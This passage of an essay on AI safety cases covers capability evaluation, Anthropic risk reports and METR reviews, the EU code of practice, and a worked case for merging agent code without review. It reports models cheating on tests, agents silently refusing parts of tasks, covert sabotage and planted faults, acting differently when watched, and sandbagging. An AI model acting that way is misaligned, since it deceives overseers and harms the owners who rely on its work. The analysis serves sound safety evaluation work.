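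Cheating can break this argument at step 6. Goemans and colleagues suggest taking some of the puzzles from Cybench. Claude Opus 4.8 honestly solved eight of 23 tasks there when it was not warned about cheating, and 20 when it was. Suppose the danger threshold were 12 tasks. A developer who gave no warning and counted cheated runs as failures would report eight and conclude that the model was too weak to be dangerous, although it could honestly solve 20.

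The last steps of the template are mostly for finding reasons a score might be too low. Anyone reusing it to argue that an agent can work alone would also have to look for reasons the score might be too high, such as leaked answers, extra attempts and false acceptances.

### Why one pass rate can't support both arguments

If a model succeeds in 5% of single attempts at a cyberattack, an attacker who can make 50 independent attempts will succeed at least once 92% of the time. If an agent gets 95% of routine code changes right, it will get 50 in a row right only 8% of the time. The single-attempt scores matter little to an attacker who needs one success or an owner who needs every change to be right, even though both scores look reassuring.

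An inability argument needs an *upper bound*, a level that the model's performance won't exceed even under the best conditions an attacker could arrange. An argument for unattended work needs a *lower bound*, a level that performance won't fall below under the conditions of use. Poor prompting makes a model look weaker than it is, which is dangerous in an inability argument. A test that accepts wrong answers makes it look stronger, which is dangerous in an argument for unattended work. In either argument, the other error leads only to excess caution or waste.

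Chance can also make a model seem less capable of a dangerous task, or more reliable at a routine one, than it is. If a model fails all ten attempts at a dangerous task, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, another ten attempts would include at least one success 95% of the time. If an agent succeeds in all ten attempts at a routine task, its true success rate could be as low as 74%.

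The table applies this to each way of raising a score.

| | To argue that a model can't do harm | To argue that an agent can work unattended | What to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retries | Allow as many attempts as an attacker could make, and count one success as enough | Count the first attempt, or the final output of the retry loop that the owner will deploy | Attempts and submissions per task, and how the evaluator chose among them |
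| Scaffold and budget | Use the best scaffold and largest budget that an attacker could have, and add a margin for later improvements | Use the deployed scaffold and budget | The scaffold's version, the token limit and any feedback during the run |
| Rollback | Let the agent restore a practice system and try again, and don't assume that a victim could recover | Give credit for an undo only if it came in time and left no outside effects | Wrong actions, how many the software undid, and what remained |
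| Cheated runs | Count them as successes, or remove the shortcut and rerun | Count them as failures | The definition of cheating, the number of attempts and the score under each way of counting |
| Unconfirmed results | Count them as successes until someone shows otherwise | Count them as failures until someone confirms them | Their number, and both error rates of the check |

The choice in the fourth row alone moved METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol from 11 hours to more than 270. The cautious choice in the second column can make a harmless model look dangerous. Removing the shortcut and rerunning the task takes more work than relabelling the old runs, but the new result is useful for both arguments.

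### Elicitation and cheating in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has published some of the real documents closest to a safety case. The first was a pilot report on sabotage by its own models (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic says it called this a "risk report" because it was not arguing that it had reached a specific, predetermined level of risk. In the report, Anthropic claimed that the models had weak deception capabilities on complex tasks, but added a caveat under the evaluations for this claim: "We lack high confidence in our elicitation of these capabilities."

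An inability argument depends on elicitation, so this is a serious gap in that part of the case. The pilot did not depend on this claim alone, because it also argued that the models had no consistent dangerous goals. It discussed reward hacking as evidence about the models' goals, which is a reasonable use of cheated runs but doesn't settle how to score them when measuring what a model can do. METR (2025) reviewed the case, which covers nine ways that sabotage could lead to a later catastrophe, and agreed that the risk was low.

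Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, gives low reliability a different role. To show that the model could not have undermined its own alignment assessment, Anthropic cites its "limited reliability on complex tasks". This seems to conflict with the rule that one success is enough, but secret sabotage differs from an open attack because a failed attempt may expose the model. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, someone notices a failed attempt with probability d, and the model can keep trying until it succeeds or someone notices. Then

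chance of success before anyone notices = s / (s + (1 − s)d)

If each attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding and people notice half of the failures, the model eventually succeeds 18% of the time. If they notice only 5%, it succeeds 69% of the time, and if they never notice, it is certain to succeed eventually. Unreliability is therefore good evidence of safety only if the developer also shows that people would notice failed attempts.

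People may not notice when an agent departs from its task. An article on Webull about Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes Claude agents that refused parts of an assigned task, which nobody noticed until a manual review three days later. The argument that a model is safe because it can't act secretly also works only for harm that requires secrecy. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) identifies a gap of this kind in another safety case. Part of that case argued that a model without stealth and situational awareness could not do harm by scheming, but it had not shown that every path to harm required both. The complete case closed the gap by examining the paths separately and adding controls.

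Outside reviewers have found weaknesses in these reports. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence on Opus 4.6 generally clear but wanted more analysis in places. METR was more critical of the automated-research section in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which argued that there was very low catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model automating research in any field. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. A conclusion without adequate support may still be true, but it should not be used to justify giving a model more freedom.

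Anthropic also narrowed a claim in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview three days after releasing it, clarifying that its staff had tried to defeat only one key component of the system for monitoring training. A safety case should match each piece of evidence to the exact component tested, since a reader would otherwise assume that the whole system had passed.

Assumptions can fail without anyone noticing. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, filters that should block help with biological weapons did not run on 133 million contractor chats over 11 months, until April 2026. Anthropic found no evidence of misuse, but any argument that relied on the filters was wrong about those chats, however well the filters had done in tests. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, Zvi (2026)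 wrote that he had expected some mistakes at least as bad and considered it moderately good news that Anthropic had disclosed the ones it made.

### What the EU code and company policies require

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers an optional way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They may also show compliance in other ways, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The code's safety chapter applies only to the few developers whose models pose "systemic risk". The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on August 2, 2026.

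The code asks for several things that an inability argument needs:

- Testers must use state-of-the-art elicitation, and must at least match the abilities of likely misusers and the scaffolds and tools of expected use.
- They need enough staff and money to find bugs and refusals that could artificially lower a score.
- The developer has to leave a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation.
- Its report to the EU's AI Office must explain how testers elicited and scored the model, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

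These rules give much less attention to scores that are too high. The code lists "lack of performance reliability" as a possible source of risk, but it sets no minimum success rate and doesn't require a single-attempt result. Its general standard of "internal validity" does rule out flawed methods, and the code mentions detailed inspection of test runs as one way to meet that standard. Five samples are too few for such an inspection, though the AI Office can ask for more. If an agent cheats in 10% of runs, five random samples will include a cheated run only 41% of the time.

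Developers also have to state when their justification would no longer hold, and update the report if something materially undermines it, such as new tools, more computing power per task, changed uses or serious incidents. These requirements are close to what a safety case for unattended work needs.

The chapter covers models, so it does not by itself require a safety case from a company that builds an agent on someone else's model. The European Commission says that the AI Act has no separate category for agents and that its rules for models and systems apply to them. An agent that counts as a high-risk system must have risk management, logs and human oversight, among other things. An agent that merges code for an ordinary website is probably not high-risk, so its owner would have to choose a standard.

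Companies also emphasise upper bounds. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight companies' elicitation with the code. It records methods including flexible token limits in cyber tests and pass@5 results in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Pass@5 suits a weapons test because a misuser may need only one success in five attempts, but it could greatly overstate how well the same model does unattended work.

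Anthropic's scaling policy defines one threshold by results instead of test scores. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a post about the August report, quotes the threshold as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress." A pass rate can't show whether a model has reached it, because much of the AI's output could pass its tests without adding to the useful research that staff complete. Anthropic would need to know how much of that research its staff complete with AI and how much they would have completed without it.

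### A safety case for merging code without review

Suppose a company runs a website for booking sports courts, and its agent proposes about 875 code changes a month. The company wants to merge the ones that pass its checks without having an engineer read them. The agent has permission to change only the website's ordinary code, not payments, logins, personal data, the database structure or the checks themselves, because mistakes in those areas could have irreversible effects.

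Each change has its own switch that sends customers back to the old code. The old code stays in place for 48 hours, after which other changes begin to depend on the new version. In this invented case, a "lasting fault" is a faulty change that the company does not switch off within those 48 hours.

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Over the next three months, this version of the agent will cause no more than 6 lasting faults per 1,000 merged changes |
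| Harm limit | 6 per 1,000 is the company's record for changes that engineers wrote and colleagues reviewed; a new change also reaches only 5% of customers in its first 48 hours |
| Evidence | For four months, engineers carefully reviewed all 3,500 proposed changes and found 3,200 right and 300 wrong |
| False acceptance | The checks accepted 30 of the 300 wrong changes (10%), along with 2,970 of the right ones |
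| Undo window | 48 hours; the company practises switching off a change every month |
| Detection delay | On a copy of the website with recorded customer traffic, monitoring noticed 15 of the 30 accepted faults within three hours and 22 within 48 hours |

The checks accepted 3,000 changes, of which 30 (1%) were faulty. Monitoring would have missed eight of those until it was too late, a rate of 2.7 lasting faults per 1,000 accepted changes. The 95% upper confidence bound on that rate is 4.8 per 1,000, which is below the harm limit.

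If the trial had lasted only two months, the company might have had four lasting faults in 1,500 accepted changes. The rate would have been the same, but the upper limit would have been 6.1, just above the harm limit. If the undo window had been only three hours, 15 of the 30 faults would have lasted, and the upper limit would have been 7.7.

The calculation assumes that the reviewers recognise faults, which the company can test by planting some. If reviewers find 90% of them, the upper limit rises from 4.8 to about 5.3, and if they find fewer than 80%, the case fails. Even this correction could be too small, because reviewers and monitoring may miss the same faults. The case also assumes that future requests and customers will resemble those in the trial.

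With permission in place, the agent would merge about 750 changes a month without prior review, and about two would become lasting faults. People would still handle the 125 or so that the checks reject. Engineers would also examine a random 75 of the merged changes each month. Any of these events would withdraw the permission:

- someone changes the model, the scaffold, its instructions or the checks;
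- the monthly sample contains three or more faulty changes;
- monitoring or sampling stops for a day;
- a practice switch-off fails;
- the agent tampers with a check or a record, or acts outside its permissions, even once.

The sample rule gives a false alarm in about 4% of months if 1% of merged changes are faulty, and an alarm in about 73% of months if the share rises to 5%. If the company withdraws permission, engineers go back to reviewing every change before it goes live, but the agent can keep working. The company therefore has less reason to ignore an alarm than if it had to shut the agent down.

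### Objections to the proposal

#### The cost of the trial

If reviewing a change costs $50, letting the agent work alone saves about $37,500 a month, so extending the trial from two months to four costs about $75,000. If the company switches to a new model every four months, each four-month trial ends just as the model it tested is replaced, and the agent never works alone.

The company can avoid some of this work. It already reviews code, so a trial mostly adds more careful reading and record-keeping. It can give a new model the old requests, test it for errors that earlier versions made, and start it with narrower permissions. Engineers still have to judge the new model's changes. This company may benefit more from keeping an older model for a year than from switching to a slightly better one with no record.

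#### Agents that are better than people

By its second month, the agent had caused 2.7 lasting faults per 1,000, compared with 6 for the company's engineers. Refusing permission at that point seems to hold the agent to a higher standard than people, and the company did demand more certainty than the comparison strictly required. At 80% confidence, the upper limit after two months would have been 4.5 per 1,000, and the company could have given permission then.

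A safety case should let the owner choose a confidence level that suits the harm, and state it. For faults that reach few customers and are fairly easy to repair, 80% confidence may be sensible. Waiting costs this company only money, since engineers review the changes in the meantime. If nobody would do the work without the agent, waiting can also cause harm, and the case should count that too. The human fault rate needs the same scrutiny as the agent's, because it includes only the faults that someone found.

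#### Agents that behave differently when tested

The hardest objection is that thousands of correct changes are weak evidence about an agent that deliberately behaves well while people are checking. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which frontier models working as agents covertly changed code. An agent that planted a fault in one change out of 10,000 would have a 74% chance of planting none in the 3,000 changes accepted during the 3,500-change trial, and one that waited until the reviews stopped would certainly pass.

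Continued random review helps, especially if the agent can't tell which changes engineers will read. Using real requests for the trial also helps, since they give the agent fewer clues that it is being tested. But both measures mainly help engineers find faults that are common or easy to see. If an agent plants one well-hidden fault, there is a 90% chance that the change containing it won't be in that month's sample, and engineers might miss it even if they read the change.

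The company therefore needs a second argument, with an upper bound. It could instruct the agent to hide faults in its changes, give it the best available scaffold and many attempts, and count every fault that gets past both the checks and the monitoring. The checks' 10% false-acceptance rate helped keep the share of faulty merged changes down to 1% when the faults were honest mistakes. But an agent that plants ten faults could expect to get one past the same checks, or more if it chose faults that the checks rarely catch.

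A model that deliberately underperformed could also pass this test. Fine-tuning it on examples of well-hidden faults makes that harder, but Clymer and colleagues warn that researchers don't yet have a good understanding of when fine-tuning reveals everything a model can do. This objection becomes more serious as models get better at hiding faults. For now, the company can limit the damage by keeping the agent away from payments, logins and personal data, provided the website's ordinary code can't reach them.
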